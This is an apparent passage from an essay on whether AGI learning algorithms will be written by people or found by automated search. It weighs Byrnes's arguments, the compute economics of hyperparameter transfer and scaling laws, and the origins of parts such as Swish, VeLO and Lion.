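The most serious counter-example in the thread was GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had released in 2020. It can pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. If the prompt contains several English words with their French equivalents and then one more English word, the model will usually supply the French. Its parameters don't change. Whatever it picks up from the examples exists only in its activations, the temporary values that the network computes as it reads.

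Two commenters pointed out that GPT-3 had a learning algorithm by Byrnes's own description. He had said that an AGI should be able to read a book and then understand the subject better, and GPT-3 could do that with a thousand-word article. Gradient descent had found the procedure it used, which no person had written or could explain. One of them added that if "learning algorithm" means an algorithm that people understand, it is hardly surprising that people designed all of them.

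Byrnes added a note to his post accepting that GPT-3 "sorta" learns as information passes through its 96 layers, but he denied that this kind of learning could be enough for AGI by itself. A person who has never seen a banana hat understands one immediately by combining what they know about bananas and hats, and he thought GPT-3's activations did something similar. Linear algebra has too many new ideas that build on other new ideas to be understood this way. People learn it by changing the connections in their brains, and he thought a model would have to change its parameters.

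The commenter whom Byrnes addresses as Rohin was not persuaded, and argued that a system could learn linear algebra by editing notes in an external memory, just as people need paper for mathematics. Byrnes replied that someone starting work as a bicycle mechanic soon knows thousands of connected facts about how a loose chain looks, feels and sounds. Each fact comes to mind when relevant, and Byrnes thought that notes on paper, or a long list of activations, could not be organised well enough to work like that. Another commenter found it odd that a model might store English in one form because it learned it in training, and French in another because it learned it afterwards. Rohin thought this perfectly possible. He expected developers to keep updating the parameters, but in cycles, with days or more between rounds of training.

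They agreed that they disagreed about whether a reasonably efficient AGI could do without editing its own parameters after training. That is a rather different question from who designs learning algorithms, on which the commenters seem to have had the stronger case. GPT-3 is an example of the meta-learning in Clune's second pillar, except that nobody set out to produce it. Most of the in-context learner's design came from the training process, and people didn't know in advance how it would learn, so it passes the test for extreme search if each stretch of text counts as a small learning problem.

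It also avoids the argument about slow runs. Training on text corrects the learner at every word instead of scoring it once a month, so the learner can take in an enormous amount of information.

Byrnes had given a reason to doubt that this would work well. A system rewarded for answering questions about a biology textbook can succeed by learning from the book or by already knowing what it says. The more it knows at the start, the less it gains by learning, so he could not see how training would encourage both. Ordinary text partly answers this objection because it contains details that earlier training could not reveal, such as the names of a story's characters or figures that appear only in one report. A model that picks these up as it reads will predict the next page better, however much it knew before.

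An important part of his position survives. In-context learning did not replace gradient descent or the Transformer, both of which people had written. It is a second learner that arose inside a system whose first learner they understood. He thought it limited partly because GPT-3 could take in only a short stretch of text. That reason is much weaker now that later models accept contexts hundreds of times longer. But he keeps a more general reason in the 2026 revision, where he still argues that a designer who relies on activations has to solve the central problem of AGI twice, once for learning during training and once for learning afterwards, while a single algorithm that never stops learning would need to solve it only once.

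### The speed of a black box

Byrnes also thinks that an algorithm nobody understands will run slowly. He compares the fast Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, with quicksort, which sorts a list. When a programmer writes them in ordinary code, a compiler translates each into instructions that suit it, so the processor does quite different things in the two cases. But two trained networks with the same architecture make the processor perform nearly the same sequence of multiplications, even if one predicts English words and the other predicts pixels.

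Suppose a network learns a method that requires sorting a list. The programmers didn't know it would need to do this and gave it no sorting routine, so it has to sort by multiplying matrices, which could be orders of magnitude slower than ordinary code. A hypothetical "superintelligent compiler" could recognise what the network was doing and rewrite it as efficient code, but Byrnes doesn't expect one before AGI. A team that designed the same algorithm by hand would have the faster version from the start and wouldn't need to run the search.

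One commenter thought the penalty would be small, because developers can choose an architecture that suits the best available hardware, and training will find ways to use the operations it does well. The commenter argued that for any two algorithms the overhead can't exceed a factor of two, since a circuit could contain both, and expected a well-chosen general circuit to run basically any algorithm of interest with an overhead far below a factor of ten. Byrnes answered with the example of tree search, which has to query a model, keep track of its place, play out an imaginary game, and then go back and record the result. He could not picture a plain long short-term memory network doing this except by laboriously imitating a general-purpose computer.

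Neither Byrnes nor the commenter had measurements. The commenter's factor of two depends on how much the algorithms have in common, since the same construction could give a factor of ten for ten unrelated algorithms. Byrnes admitted that the network he chose was out of date in 2021. He proposed using better architectures, which he expected people to invent.

However, Byrnes's argument applies to fewer cases than he suggests, because it covers only learning algorithms hidden in a network's weights. AutoML-Zero produced a program, and Co-Reyes and colleagues found losses in the form of formulas, so a compiler can treat both exactly as it treats human work. Byrnes himself wrote that an automated search over assembly code, the processor's own instructions, would solve the problem, but he didn't think it was feasible. For searches that produce readable code, the objection about speed reduces to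 the earlier one about how much computation the search takes.

### If the code is too hard to write

Slow progress in meta-learning had also made the commenter who doubted the penalty somewhat more pessimistic about producing AGI by training a learner from end to end. They thought it might take 10³³ operations with foreseeable methods rather than 10²⁸, which is still far from saying it will never happen.

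The commenter gave no derivation for either number, and Byrnes's reply did not address them, but they still help show what is at stake. If training runs start at the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP assumed in the discussion of the evolution anchor and grow fivefold every year, they would reach 10²⁸ FLOP in just under two years and 10³³ in nine. If the larger figure is right, the 2021 case against end-to-end search amounted to an argument that it would be delayed by about seven years. The evolution anchor, at 10⁴¹ FLOP, is a hundred million times larger than that figure.

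Byrnes thinks that researchers in neuroscience and AI are making healthy progress towards writing the learning algorithm by hand and may well finish it within decades. He argues that anyone who instead thinks this is impossible, or would take hundreds of years, ought to expect evolution from scratch to win. Even if it took trillions of dollars and decades of computing, it would be the shortest route, and a government or company would eventually pay for it.

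Byrnes and Clune really disagree about whether people can design the algorithm. Clune looked at 58 building blocks and doubted that people could put them together, while Byrnes thinks they can because the brain, in his view, runs on a manageable number of learning principles. The bit counts cannot settle this, since they describe algorithms that people have already written, and the disagreement is about one they haven't. GPT-3 gives Byrnes some support. A simple human-written algorithm, trained to predict text, had acquired a great deal of common sense, which many people would once have thought required something stranger.

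### Understanding and steering the result

In 2021 Byrnes said he had no idea which route would make it easier to build a safe AGI. He has since come to favor human design, and says this is one of the rare cases where he expects what he hopes for.

One reason is that if people wrote an AGI's learning algorithm, they would know which part of the AGI was its model of the world and which was its value function, even though both would be huge and hard to interpret. Evolution from scratch would produce a single, larger black box, and people would be lucky even to find those parts in it. Clune expected much the same of his AI-GAs, so the two sides agree about this drawback.

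The other reason concerns an AGI's motives. Byrnes divides the brain into a part that learns from scratch and a part that steers it. The steering part, chiefly the hypothalamus and brainstem, supplies the innate drives. In an AGI it would correspond to the reward function and the code around it. If people write that code, they control how it works and can watch it run. He considers this one of the most powerful means of shaping an AGI's motives, and an evolutionary search would remove most of it.

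Some people hope that a search in which many agents have to cooperate might produce kindness, since evolution gave humans their social instincts. Byrnes suspects that this hope motivates projects such as Melting Pot, DeepMind's collection of multi-agent environments. In February 2026 he added an objection that applies to any outer loop, however modest. A search can only return something from its search space, so if every reward function in that space leads to a callous AGI, extra computation won't help. He thinks this could easily happen, because he believes that a safe AGI needs a highly unusual kind of reward function, which people would have to think of before a search could include it.

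Limited searches over motives are less worrying. A search adjusted the internal rewards of DeepMind's 2018 capture-the-flag agents, but anyone could still read off how much each agent valued taking a flag. Byrnes accepts searches of this kind. The danger he describes comes from not knowing what the parts of a system are, and people may understand a short formula found by search better than a trillion parameters filled in by a hand-written algorithm.

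He also doesn't claim that human design makes AGI safe. The algorithm he expects people to write would never stop learning, which he considers a serious problem in itself. An AGI that sincerely tries to be helpful today will have new ideas and read new books, and six months later it may want something else. He compares it to a newly sworn-in president who wants to stay honest but has no way to guarantee it.

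## Why laboratories bought larger models rather than wider searches, 2020 to 2026

Byrnes also predicts that as researchers can afford more compute, they will spend it on bigger models and better training procedures rather than on searching a larger space of learning algorithms. For the largest language models, a search made up of complete training runs was never feasible. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 processors for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per processor-hour. At the low end of all three ranges, one run cost about $130 million, and 200 runs would have cost $26 billion, about five times what OpenAI spent on all its research and training compute in 2024.

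A search has to use small models, and its results have to hold for large ones. Whether the search is worth doing also depends on what the laboratory would gain by spending the same money on training a larger model.

### The return on a larger run

Jared Kaplan and colleagues in 2020, and Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues in 2022, found that the loss of language models falls smoothly as the models and their datasets grow. Researchers call such regularities scaling laws. Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, use this form for a model of fixed size:

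L(D) = L₀ + A · D^(−γ)

D is the number of training tokens (words or parts of words), L₀ is the loss the model would approach with unlimited text, and A and γ are constants fitted to measurements. If γ were 0.3, each tenfold increase in text would halve the gap between L and L₀. Zhou and colleagues trained models on about 120 billion tokens and used the curve to extrapolate to 500 billion.

A laboratory also has to divide its compute between a larger model and more text. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) adopts Hoffmann and colleagues' rule of about 20 tokens per parameter. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so under this rule a hundred times the compute can train a model ten times as large on ten times as much text. The laboratory can estimate how far the loss will fall before spending the money.

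A search over learning algorithms offers no such estimate. It may find a large improvement, or it may do about as well as random sampling, as several architecture searches did before 2021. But a larger training run isn't always the best choice either. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI increased training compute about 100-fold with each numbered generation of GPT until GPT-5, which used less than GPT-4.5.

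### When a search pays for itself

Suppose a laboratory spends a fraction s of a fixed budget on search, which leaves 1 − s for the final run. If the search makes that run m times as efficient, each FLOP does the work that m FLOP did before. The search pays if

m(1 − s) > 1

A search that takes a fifth of the budget has to make the final run more than 1.25 times as efficient, and one that takes half has to make it more than twice as efficient. In general, a search that uses c times as much of the budget as the final run has to make that run more than 1 + c times as efficient.

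Two hundred trials at full scale cost 200 times as much as the final run, so they would have to make it more than 201 times as efficient. Two hundred proxy runs, each with a thousandth of the compute, cost a fifth as much as the final run, so m needs to exceed only 1.2. (The search then takes a sixth of the total budget, which is why the figure is 1.2 and not 1.25.)

Uncertainty about the result counts slightly against the search. Suppose the search takes a fifth of the budget and is equally likely to give m = 1.5 or to find nothing, leaving m = 1. The final run is then worth either 1.2 or 0.8 times the original budget. The average is exactly 1, but because returns to compute diminish, the possible loss slightly outweighs the possible gain. However, the formula counts the whole search against one run, while a good result can serve several models.

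### Copying settings from a small model

Proxy runs use little compute, but they are useful only if settings that suit a small model also suit a large one, and under the usual conventions they often don't. In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) trained simple image classifiers with layers between 256 and 8,192 units wide. The best learning rate shifted by roughly a factor of ten over that range.

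They explain the problem with a tiny network that has two lists of n weights, U and V, and multiplies its input x by the sum V₁U₁ + … + VₙUₙ. At the start the weights are random, so positive and negative terms largely cancel. One step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 1 adds θU to V and θV to U, where θ depends on the error. The output now includes the term

θ (U₁² + … + Uₙ²) x

The squares of U's entries can't cancel, and since the entries are around 1 in size, the squares add up to about n. The same learning rate therefore changes the output by about 256θx at width 256 and by about 4,096θx at width 4,096.

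A lower learning rate for the whole network would prevent this, but then other parts, such as the table that turns words into lists of numbers, would hardly learn. The maximal update parametrisation, or μP, gives each kind of weight its own rule, so that every layer changes at about the same speed at any width. With the common optimiser Adam, a model 16 times as wide uses a sixteenth of the learning rate for the weights between its hidden layers but the same rate for the word table. μP also starts the output weights at smaller values and rescales the attention calculation. These rules, which people derived mathematically, make a small search useful for a large model.

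A laboratory using μP tunes a small model and copies the settings to the large one. Yang and colleagues tested this on a translation model with 40 million parameters and a small model a quarter as wide. With the same compute, they could try five random settings on the full model or 64 on the small one, and they repeated each search 25 times. The median translation score was 35.33 when they tuned the small model and 35.00 when they tuned the full model directly. The gap was wider at the 25th percentile of searches, where the scores were 35.27 and 33.62. When they copied settings without μP, training broke down.

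The largest test in "Tensor Programs V" (2022) used a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters. A random search over hyperparameters, run on a proxy model with 40 million parameters, used 7 per cent as much compute as training the large model. The tuned model reached a validation loss of 1.98, compared with 2.03 for a rerun with OpenAI's original settings, and the paper describes its performance as comparable to that of the GPT-3 model with 13 billion parameters.

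If tuning made the model as good as one twice its size, m was about 2, far above the 1.07 needed. But Yang and colleagues report two flaws in the comparison. The rerun used an older form of attention by mistake, and the tuned model used more precise arithmetic because its training kept diverging. The results were also uneven. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the tuned model scored 74.7 per cent when given several examples, while OpenAI's original 6.7-billion-parameter model had scored 79.1. The experiment therefore shows that tuning with little compute can produce a good large model, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the tuning.

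### Measuring how the best setting moves

μP tries to keep the best setting in the same place as the model grows. Researchers can also let it move, measure the movement on small models and extrapolate. *Predictable Scale* (2025) describes the largest exercise of this kind among the studies discussed here. Its researchers trained 3,700 language models, using nearly a million hours on H800 processors, and found that the best learning rate follows a power law in model size and data, while the best batch size depends mainly on data. This was a very large search by the standards of earlier sections, though over only a couple of numbers. Because the team published the result for others to use, the cost need not fall on a single model.

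Zhou and colleagues found a similar law with far fewer runs. For each model size they tried seven learning rates and fitted a parabola through the losses to find the lowest point. They then fitted the best rates for four model sizes with

η = 38.4588 · N^(−0.2219) · D^(−0.3509)

where N is the number of parameters. According to this formula, doubling the model lowers the best learning rate by about 14 per cent and doubling the data lowers it by about 22 per cent. They used the fitted rate to train models with 4 and 12 billion parameters, and both did better on tests of general knowledge than versions with settings transferred by an extended form of μP.

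In *Let's Scale Step by Step*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) combined the two approaches to set the learning rate for a model by the Korean company Kakao. The model is a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, so it uses 17 billion of its 155 billion parameters for each token. They used μP to carry the learning rate across widths and a fitted line to extend it from short runs to ten trillion tokens. This took five proxy runs, and the final run used about 98 times as much compute as all five together. A conventional search would have added runs at larger model sizes and used nearly five times as much compute as theirs. The large model trained stably at the predicted rate, but a single successful run can't show that the rate was the best one.

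| Search | Cost relative to the final run | Efficiency gain needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 200 trials at full scale | 200 | 201 times |
| 200 proxy runs at a thousandth of the scale | 0.2 | 1.2 times |
| Yang and colleagues, GPT-3 | 0.07 | 1.07 times |
| Kim and colleagues, Kakao's model | 0.01 | 1.01 times |

### A search over 79 settings

All of these searches covered only a few settings. In *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch & Duration*, Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues (2025) at Apple ran a wider search that gave each part of a language model its own learning rate, initialization scale and other settings, 79 in all. The search trained a 50-million-parameter model up to 5,000 times and took 6,730 GPU-hours. It tried small random changes to the best settings found so far, because an unrestricted random search kept landing on settings that made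 training fail.

On the small model, even the best settings shared by all parts needed 2.3 times as much training to reach the same loss. After transfer to a larger model, the ratio fell to 1.32. This saves about 24 per cent (0.32/1.32) of a run's compute, so the search saves more compute than it uses on runs that would otherwise have taken more than about 27,800 GPU-hours.

The search probably used more compute than it saved on the larger run the researchers were targeting. They describe that run inconsistently. In some places it uses 420 or about 600 times the compute of a small run, and in others it has 7.2 billion parameters, which would mean nearly 13,000 times. Each small run took about 1.35 GPU-hours. If the larger run used its processors equally well, it would have taken roughly 570 hours by the smallest of these figures and 17,000 by the largest. At the largest size, a shorter search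 could have saved more compute than it used, since 99 per cent of the gain came within the first 3,168 hours.

The low estimates imply that a run as large as GPT-4.5's takes 86 million processor-hours, so a search of 6,730 hours would save more processor-hours than it used if it made training even 0.01 per cent more efficient. If a laboratory at this scale declined such a search, the reason would therefore have to be that the gain might not carry over to the larger model. Mlodozeniec and colleagues note that their speed-ups seem to shrink slowly as models and datasets grow, and they don't know whether this comes from imperfect transfer or from a property of large models.

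Zhou and colleagues found no significant gain from separate learning rates. But they put all hidden-layer weights into one group, whereas Mlodozeniec and colleagues got most of their benefit from treating different kinds of hidden weights differently. A wider search space seems to have helped here, and people had to decide where to widen it.

### What fails to carry over

μP's theory covers width, and several other changes can upset the transfer. Yang and colleagues already excluded settings that control overfitting, such as dropout, because the right amount depends on the size of the dataset. Depth is also a problem. *Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026) describes a transfer from a 12-layer image classifier to a much deeper one trained on ImageNet, in which the large model learned too little and its test accuracy stalled halfway through training. Mlodozeniec and colleagues did get learning rates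 to transfer across depth, by shrinking what each layer adds as the number of layers grows.

The best learning rate also depends on the length of training. Yang and colleagues had found in their tests that settings carried over to longer runs, but *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) reports that longer runs favour smaller learning rates even under μP, and proposes dividing the rate by the cube root of the increase in length. Zhou and colleagues' formula is close to this, but Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a square-root rule instead. If training becomes a hundred times longer, the square-root rule cuts the rate to a tenth of its original value, and the cube-root rule to about a fifth. The studies used different training schedules, so each rule may be right for its conditions, but a laboratory using a third schedule would have to choose between them or measure again.

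Researchers also disagree about why the transfer works. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025) attributes much of it to weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. In the usual form of weight decay, the shrinkage depends on the learning rate, so μP changes it as a side effect. Transfer works well when the shrinkage doesn't depend on the learning rate, and for most of training this decay, rather than μP, keeps learning stable across widths.

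The most detailed account of failures comes from the Russian company Yandex, in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026). Yandex fitted laws on models with about 5 and 10 billion parameters to predict the learning rate and batch size for a final model with 80 billion. As is customary, it chose the settings with the lowest loss on text held back from the training data. It then tested the prediction by training one model with the predicted batch size and another with half of it, on two trillion tokens each. The smaller batch, with a recalculated learning rate, did better on ten benchmarks and worse on one, with no significant difference on the other 48. The average gain was only 0.46 percentage points, but there should have been no gain if the prediction was right.

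The fault seemed to lie partly in the measure, so an automated search guided by it would have optimised the wrong thing. When the team ranked models by loss on the held-back text, their score for agreement with the benchmark ranking was only 42 per cent. With loss on selected code or benchmark data, it rose to 93 or 94 per cent, though this comparison favours the code data because the team had chosen it for its agreement with programming benchmarks. The new data raised the predicted learning rate from 0.00051 to 0.00082, with an uncertainty of about a quarter.

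The large model had another problem that the fitted laws did not predict. Some of its internal values grew rapidly until the loss jumped. The researchers reproduced the fault in a model with fewer layers, where tests took little compute, and added a loss term that prevented it. Several ways of rewriting encyclopedia pages for training improved small models, but the gains were no longer statistically significant when the researchers combined the methods or tried them at a larger scale.

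These failures make a wide search riskier than the break-even formula suggests. μP and the fitted laws predict how a learning rate will behave in a larger model. If a search proposed a new loss function or a new kind of layer, nobody would have a comparable rule for it, and the laboratory would have to test it at several model sizes. Yandex's researchers tested two recent architecture changes this way, on models with 5 to 15 billion parameters, before adopting them. Because people chose which changes to try, they could keep the number of expensive tests small.

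### How much compute goes to experiments

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compared three companies' total spending on compute for research and development with the estimated cost of the runs that produced their released models. Those runs made up less than half of the total, although the discussion so far may suggest that laboratories spend about 1 per cent of their compute on preparation and the rest on one very large run.

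| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The newest spending figures Denain and Wu had came from MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that disclosed them when they went public in January 2026. Those figures cover earlier years. For 2026, Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute, roughly three times its 2025 budget, but does not say how much is for experiments and how much is for final runs.

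If around 80 to 90 per cent of research compute goes to something other than final training runs, Byrnes's prediction needs some qualification, because most of the money did not go directly into larger released models. Much of it seems to have gone into finding better ways to train them, which he also predicted. That work amounts to a very large outer-loop search, directed mostly by people.

But some of the remaining compute is used outside that loop. Besides experiments at various scales and basic research, Denain and Wu include generating synthetic training data and training models that the companies never released. Synthetic data can be used to train the final model, so generating it is closer to preparing an inner loop than to comparing learning algorithms. An unreleased model might have been an experiment or a failed product. The companies don't publish separate figures for these activities.

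The estimates are also rough. The OpenAI figures come from documents shown to investors in September 2024, which included projections for the rest of the year. They listed $3 billion for training and a $1 billion annual charge for research compute, whose cost was spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which puts research spending at $2 billion and the total at $5 billion. With no spreading, the total would be $4 billion and the share spent on final training runs 12 per cent. With three years, they would be $6 billion and 8 per cent, so the assumption hardly matters. The estimate for MiniMax is less certain. One model, Hailuo 02, accounts for about 40 per cent of the company's estimated training cost and could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share spent on final runs falls to about 12 per cent.

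All these shares measure spending, not FLOP. Processors often sit idle between experiments or while researchers fix a failed job, whereas a final run keeps them busy. Final runs therefore probably account for a larger share of computation than of spending.

If everything OpenAI spent outside the final runs had been search for that year's models, s in the break-even formula would be 0.904, and the search would have had to make those models more than ten times as efficient. Epoch AI's figure for algorithmic progress, mentioned in connection with the evolution anchor, is only threefold a year. But improvements accumulate, so at that rate a company that did research would overtake one that put its whole budget into final runs after a little more than two years (3^2.13 ≈ 10.4). This estimate favors the research budget, because the threefold figure covers progress from all sources, not just one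 company's experiments. The calculation also leaves out research aimed at new abilities instead of cheaper training.

The accounts don't show how widely the laboratories searched. The same sum could pay for millions of automated trials over thousands of settings, or for researchers to test a few hundred ideas one at a time at increasing scale. Either kind of spending is compatible with Byrnes's claim that the search space would stay small. Whether experiments led by people or by AI agents count as outer-loop search is a separate question.

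Companies may also hope to avoid some of this spending by learning from others. Denain and Wu suggest that developers who trail the leaders can read publications, study rival models or train on their output, and so need fewer experiments. MiniMax spent a larger share on final runs, which fits this idea, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to settle the matter. If findings spread this easily, a company that pays for a wide search bears the whole cost but shares the benefit with competitors, which gives it another reason to prefer a larger model.

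## Which parts of large language models came from search, 2017 to 2026

Developers that release a model's parameters for anyone to download often publish technical reports that list the model's parts and cite where each one came from. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) does this for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek with 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for each token. DeepSeek estimated that the model's reasoning was three to six months behind that of the best closed models. Going by the citations, automated search helped produce only one of the model's main parts, the activation function, and people had arrived at nearly the same function without search.

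| Part | What DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Two compressed forms in alternating layers | People: self-attention (2017), compression by DeepSeek |
| Position encoding | Rotary encoding on 64 dimensions of each vector | People (2021) |
| Normalisation | RMSNorm, which rescales a vector by its average size | People (2019) |
| Activation | SwiGLU | People (2020), using a function that a search found in 2017 |
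| Expert routing | 6 of 384 experts for each token, plus one shared expert | People (2024), with a simpler rule from 2021 in the first layers |
| Links between layers | Hyper-connections with a stability constraint | People (2025 and 2026) |
| Optimiser | Muon for most weights, AdamW for the rest | People (2024 and 2017) |
| Learning-rate schedule | Rise over 2,000 steps, long constant stretch, final decay | People, from shapes in common use by 2020 |
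| Data mixture | 33 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics and long documents | Filters and priorities set by DeepSeek, which gives no proportions |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro differs most from DeepSeek's earlier models in its attention. Ordinary attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, one kind of layer merges the stored entries for every 4 tokens into one, and each new token attends to only the 1,024 most relevant merged entries. The other kind merges the entries for every 128 tokens, and each new token attends to all the merged entries. In a text of a million tokens, the first kind selects from 250,000 entries and the second uses about 7,800. An architecture search could have picked 4, 128 and 1,024, but it could have found the mechanism only if someone had put its components into the search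 space.

People don't fully understand everything they added. During training the loss kept jumping, and DeepSeek's researchers traced the jumps to extreme values in the expert layers. Choosing the experts with a slightly older copy of the parameters worked as a remedy, and so did limiting the values inside SwiGLU, but *DeepSeek-V4* calls the reasons an open question. So Byrnes's claim that people understand the learning algorithms they write seems truer of the overall design than of every part.

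### Swish, a function found twice

Between matrix multiplications, a neural network applies a simple function, called an activation function, to each number. Without it, a stack of layers could do no more than a single layer. The usual choice in 2017 was ReLU, which returns x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. In *Searching for Activation Functions*, Ramachandran, Zoph and Le (2017) used automated search to look for a better function.

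They built candidates from a unit of the form b(u₁(x₁), u₂(x₂)), with 25 options for each u, such as a square or a sine, and 10 for b, such as a sum or a maximum. One unit thus allows 25 × 25 × 10 = 6,250 combinations, few enough to try them all. Combining several units gives around 10¹², so for those they used a controller like Zoph and Le's, trained with PPO. Each candidate went into a small image classifier that trained for 10,000 steps. Simple functions of one or two units did best, and the researchers singled out

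Swish(x) = x · σ(βx), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Swish is x · σ(βx), where β can be fixed or learned. It is close to x for large positive x and close to 0 for large negative x, with a smooth curve in between that dips slightly below zero. Replacing ReLU with Swish raised ImageNet accuracy by 0.9 percentage points in one network and 0.6 in another. One of the ten options for b was already σ(x₁) · x₂, so the search only had to supply βx and x as its inputs. Choosing one unit from 6,250 contributes at most 12.6 bits of information.

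Swish was also only partly new, since earlier papers had proposed special cases of it. *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed x · Φ(x), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. It suggested x · σ(1.702x) as a quick approximation, which is Swish with β = 1.702. The paper's 2023 revision also names the version with β = 1, the SiLU, and reports that it did worse than GELU but usually better than ReLU. Ramachandran and colleagues noted that Elfwing and colleagues had proposed the same β = 1 function for reinforcement learning earlier in 2017. *Activation Functions in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) credits Elfwing's group with that form but describes Swish as the first activation function to come from an automated search.

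*A Structural Interpretation of GELU and Threshold-Transmission Activations* (2026) shows that these functions share the form z · F(z), where F(z) is the probability that z exceeds a random threshold. A normally distributed threshold gives GELU, a logistic one gives SiLU, and a threshold fixed at zero gives ReLU.

Swish reached language models through Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*. He replaced the first half of the Transformer's feed-forward layer with two matrix multiplications, W and V, and used one result as a gate on the other:

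SwiGLU layer: ( Swish(xW) ∘ xV ) W₂

He fixed the adjustable parameter β at 1, which removed the only difference between Swish and the SiLU. He also made the layers a third narrower, so that three matrices needed no more parameters or computation than the original two. His results separate the effect of the gate from that of the activation function.

| Feed-forward layer | Final loss |
|---|---|
| Swish, no gate | 1.683 |
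| GELU, no gate | 1.679 |
| ReLU, no gate | 1.677 |
| Gate with no activation function | 1.648 |
| Gate with ReLU | 1.645 |
| Gate with Swish (SwiGLU) | 1.636 |
| Gate with GELU | 1.633 |

Without a gate, Swish was slightly worse than ReLU. SwiGLU improved on plain ReLU by 0.041, but 0.029 of that came from adding a gate with no activation function. Inside the gate, the human-designed GELU beat Swish by 0.003, which is too small a difference to mean much because repeated shorter runs varied by up to 0.010. If nobody had run the 2017 search, language models would probably use a GELU gate, or the same function as Swish under the name SiLU, and they would be about as good.

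Shazeer found SwiGLU by trying a handful of variants and keeping the good ones. An automated search does the same on a much larger scale. Shazeer offered no explanation for his results and attributed them to "divine benevolence". Six years later, *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still described the theoretical reasons for them as poorly understood.

### VeLO, an optimiser made of networks

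An optimiser is the part of the learning rule that turns gradients into changes of the parameters. The rule given at the start, θ ← θ − α∇L, is the simplest one, known as stochastic gradient descent (SGD) when the gradient comes from a small batch of data. Adam, which people designed in 2014, keeps two running averages for every parameter, m of its gradient and v of the gradient's square. Apart from small corrections, it applies

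θ ← θ − η m / √v

Dividing by √v lets a parameter whose gradients are always tiny move at a reasonable speed. AdamW applies weight decay as a separate step.

*VeLO* (Metz, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) replaced the update formula with neural networks. For every matrix of weights in the model being trained, a recurrent network takes in summary statistics, the current loss and the fraction of training completed. It outputs the weights of a second network, with four units in each hidden layer, which computes the change for each parameter. The recurrent network has 512 hidden units, so its internal connections alone have 4 × 512² ≈ 1 million weights, compared with SGD's single learning rate.

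The outer loop set these numbers by the same kind of evolution as in Evolved Policy Gradients. It trained each model to completion and scored the optimiser by the final loss. The tasks were randomly generated combinations of architecture, data and loss function. The search used about 4,000 TPU-months of computing over four weeks, on up to 4,000 of Google's chips. Nobody wrote the resulting learning rule, VeLO, and its makers describe some of its behaviour as unexpected. Among optimisers, VeLO is the clearest candidate for extreme outer-loop search.

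On a benchmark of 83 small tasks, VeLO trained faster than Adam with a tuned learning rate on every task. It was more than 4 times as fast on about half the tasks and more than 16 times as fast on 14 per cent. It usually beat a variant of AdamW whose settings the researchers had chosen from 1,000 trials per task. These are the developers' own results, on tasks similar to those in the search, and every model could train on one chip in under an hour.

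The search for VeLO took about 2.9 million chip-hours (4,000 × 730), which is a lot of compute, but not by the standards of a large laboratory. If we ignore differences between chips, that is 3.4 per cent of the 86 million estimated earlier for a run the size of GPT-4.5's, so VeLO would save as much compute as the search used if it made one such run 3.4 per cent more efficient. The greater obstacle is the risk of using VeLO on a model far larger than any it has trained, because the outer loop favoured tasks that ran quickly. The outer loop also rewarded only the final loss, so Metz and colleagues say that the loss may stall or even rise partway through training. A team spending $100 million on a run would find it hard to tell such a stall or rise from a failed run.

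*Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023), an independent evaluation, notes another limitation of VeLO, which is meant to need no tuning: the user must specify the number of training steps in advance. DeepSeek's schedule holds the learning rate constant for most of the run, which makes the run easier to extend.

### Lion, a short program

A search can also produce an optimiser short enough to read. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, searched over programs, as AutoML-Zero had, and three of AutoML-Zero's authors took part. The result was Lion. *Gradient Descent Algorithm Survey* (2025) explains that it mixes the current gradient with past ones, keeps only the sign of the result, and moves every parameter by the same amount. Apart from weight decay, the rule is

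θ ← θ − η · sign( β₁m + (1 − β₁)g )
m ← β₂m + (1 − β₂)g

where g is the current gradient and m a running average of earlier ones. Suppose β₁ = 0.9, m = 0.02 and g = −0.1. The mixture is 0.018 − 0.010 = 0.008, which is positive, so the parameter falls by η, even though the latest gradient alone would have raised it. A mixture of 0.8 would have had exactly the same effect. Lion stores one number per parameter where Adam stores two, which saves a lot of memory in a large model.

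Chen and colleagues report that Lion matched the quality of its rivals with as little as a fifth of the compute when pre-training image classifiers, and with less than half when training image generators. On language modelling, it performed similarly to Adam or somewhat better. Its advantage grew with batch size, and in some settings the improvement was small or not statistically significant.

Like DQNReg, Lion was found by search but is a rule that people can understand. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimisers, describes this as an advantage over a learned network, because researchers can analyse the rule and compare it with hand-designed ones. It adds that a rule found on small proxy tasks needs especially careful testing at other sizes, since those tasks may have different gradients or hardware constraints.

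### Muon and its coefficients

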